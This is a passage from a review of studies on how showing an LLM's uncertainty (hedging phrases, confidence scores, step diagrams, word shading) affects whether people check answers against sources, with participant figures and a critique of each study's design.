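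A pilot by Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, found a larger effect on checking. When an answer included "I'm not sure", people opened the source 70% of the time, compared with 30% otherwise. After opening it, they adopted 58% of answers with a relevant source and 16% of those with an irrelevant one. But the pilot had only six participants, and its reported averages imply that people who did *not* open the source adopted nearly all the answers with an irrelevant source and only 62% of those with a relevant one. This is odd, because they had no way to tell the two apart.

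Showing uncertainty in more detail can lead people to check answers less. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong, and logged the participants' clicks and searches. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words.

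The single score did not significantly change how much people checked, but it made them less confident in their own answers. With the diagram, people made fewer searches and clicked links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without uncertainty information. The shading left checking about the same but raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

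The effort account is a good explanation for the diagram's effect, since reading an analysis of the answer's weak points is easier than looking for evidence elsewhere. But the scores came from the same model as the answer, so they were a poor substitute for an independent source. People who saw the shading may have taken unshaded words as confirmed, even though the shading showed only how likely the model had been to choose each word. The displays differed in format as well as detail, so a diagram might have reduced link clicks even without any scores.

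How people respond to a doubt also depends on what the doubt is about. Participants in *U-Lens* (2026), a study of how people handle uncertainty in long answers, mostly searched the web when they doubted a name, date or number. When an answer was vague or used unfamiliar terms, they tended to ask the model again. They ignored or put off some doubts, especially when little was at stake or checking would take a lot of work. They wanted the system to first show them which parts were most worth checking.
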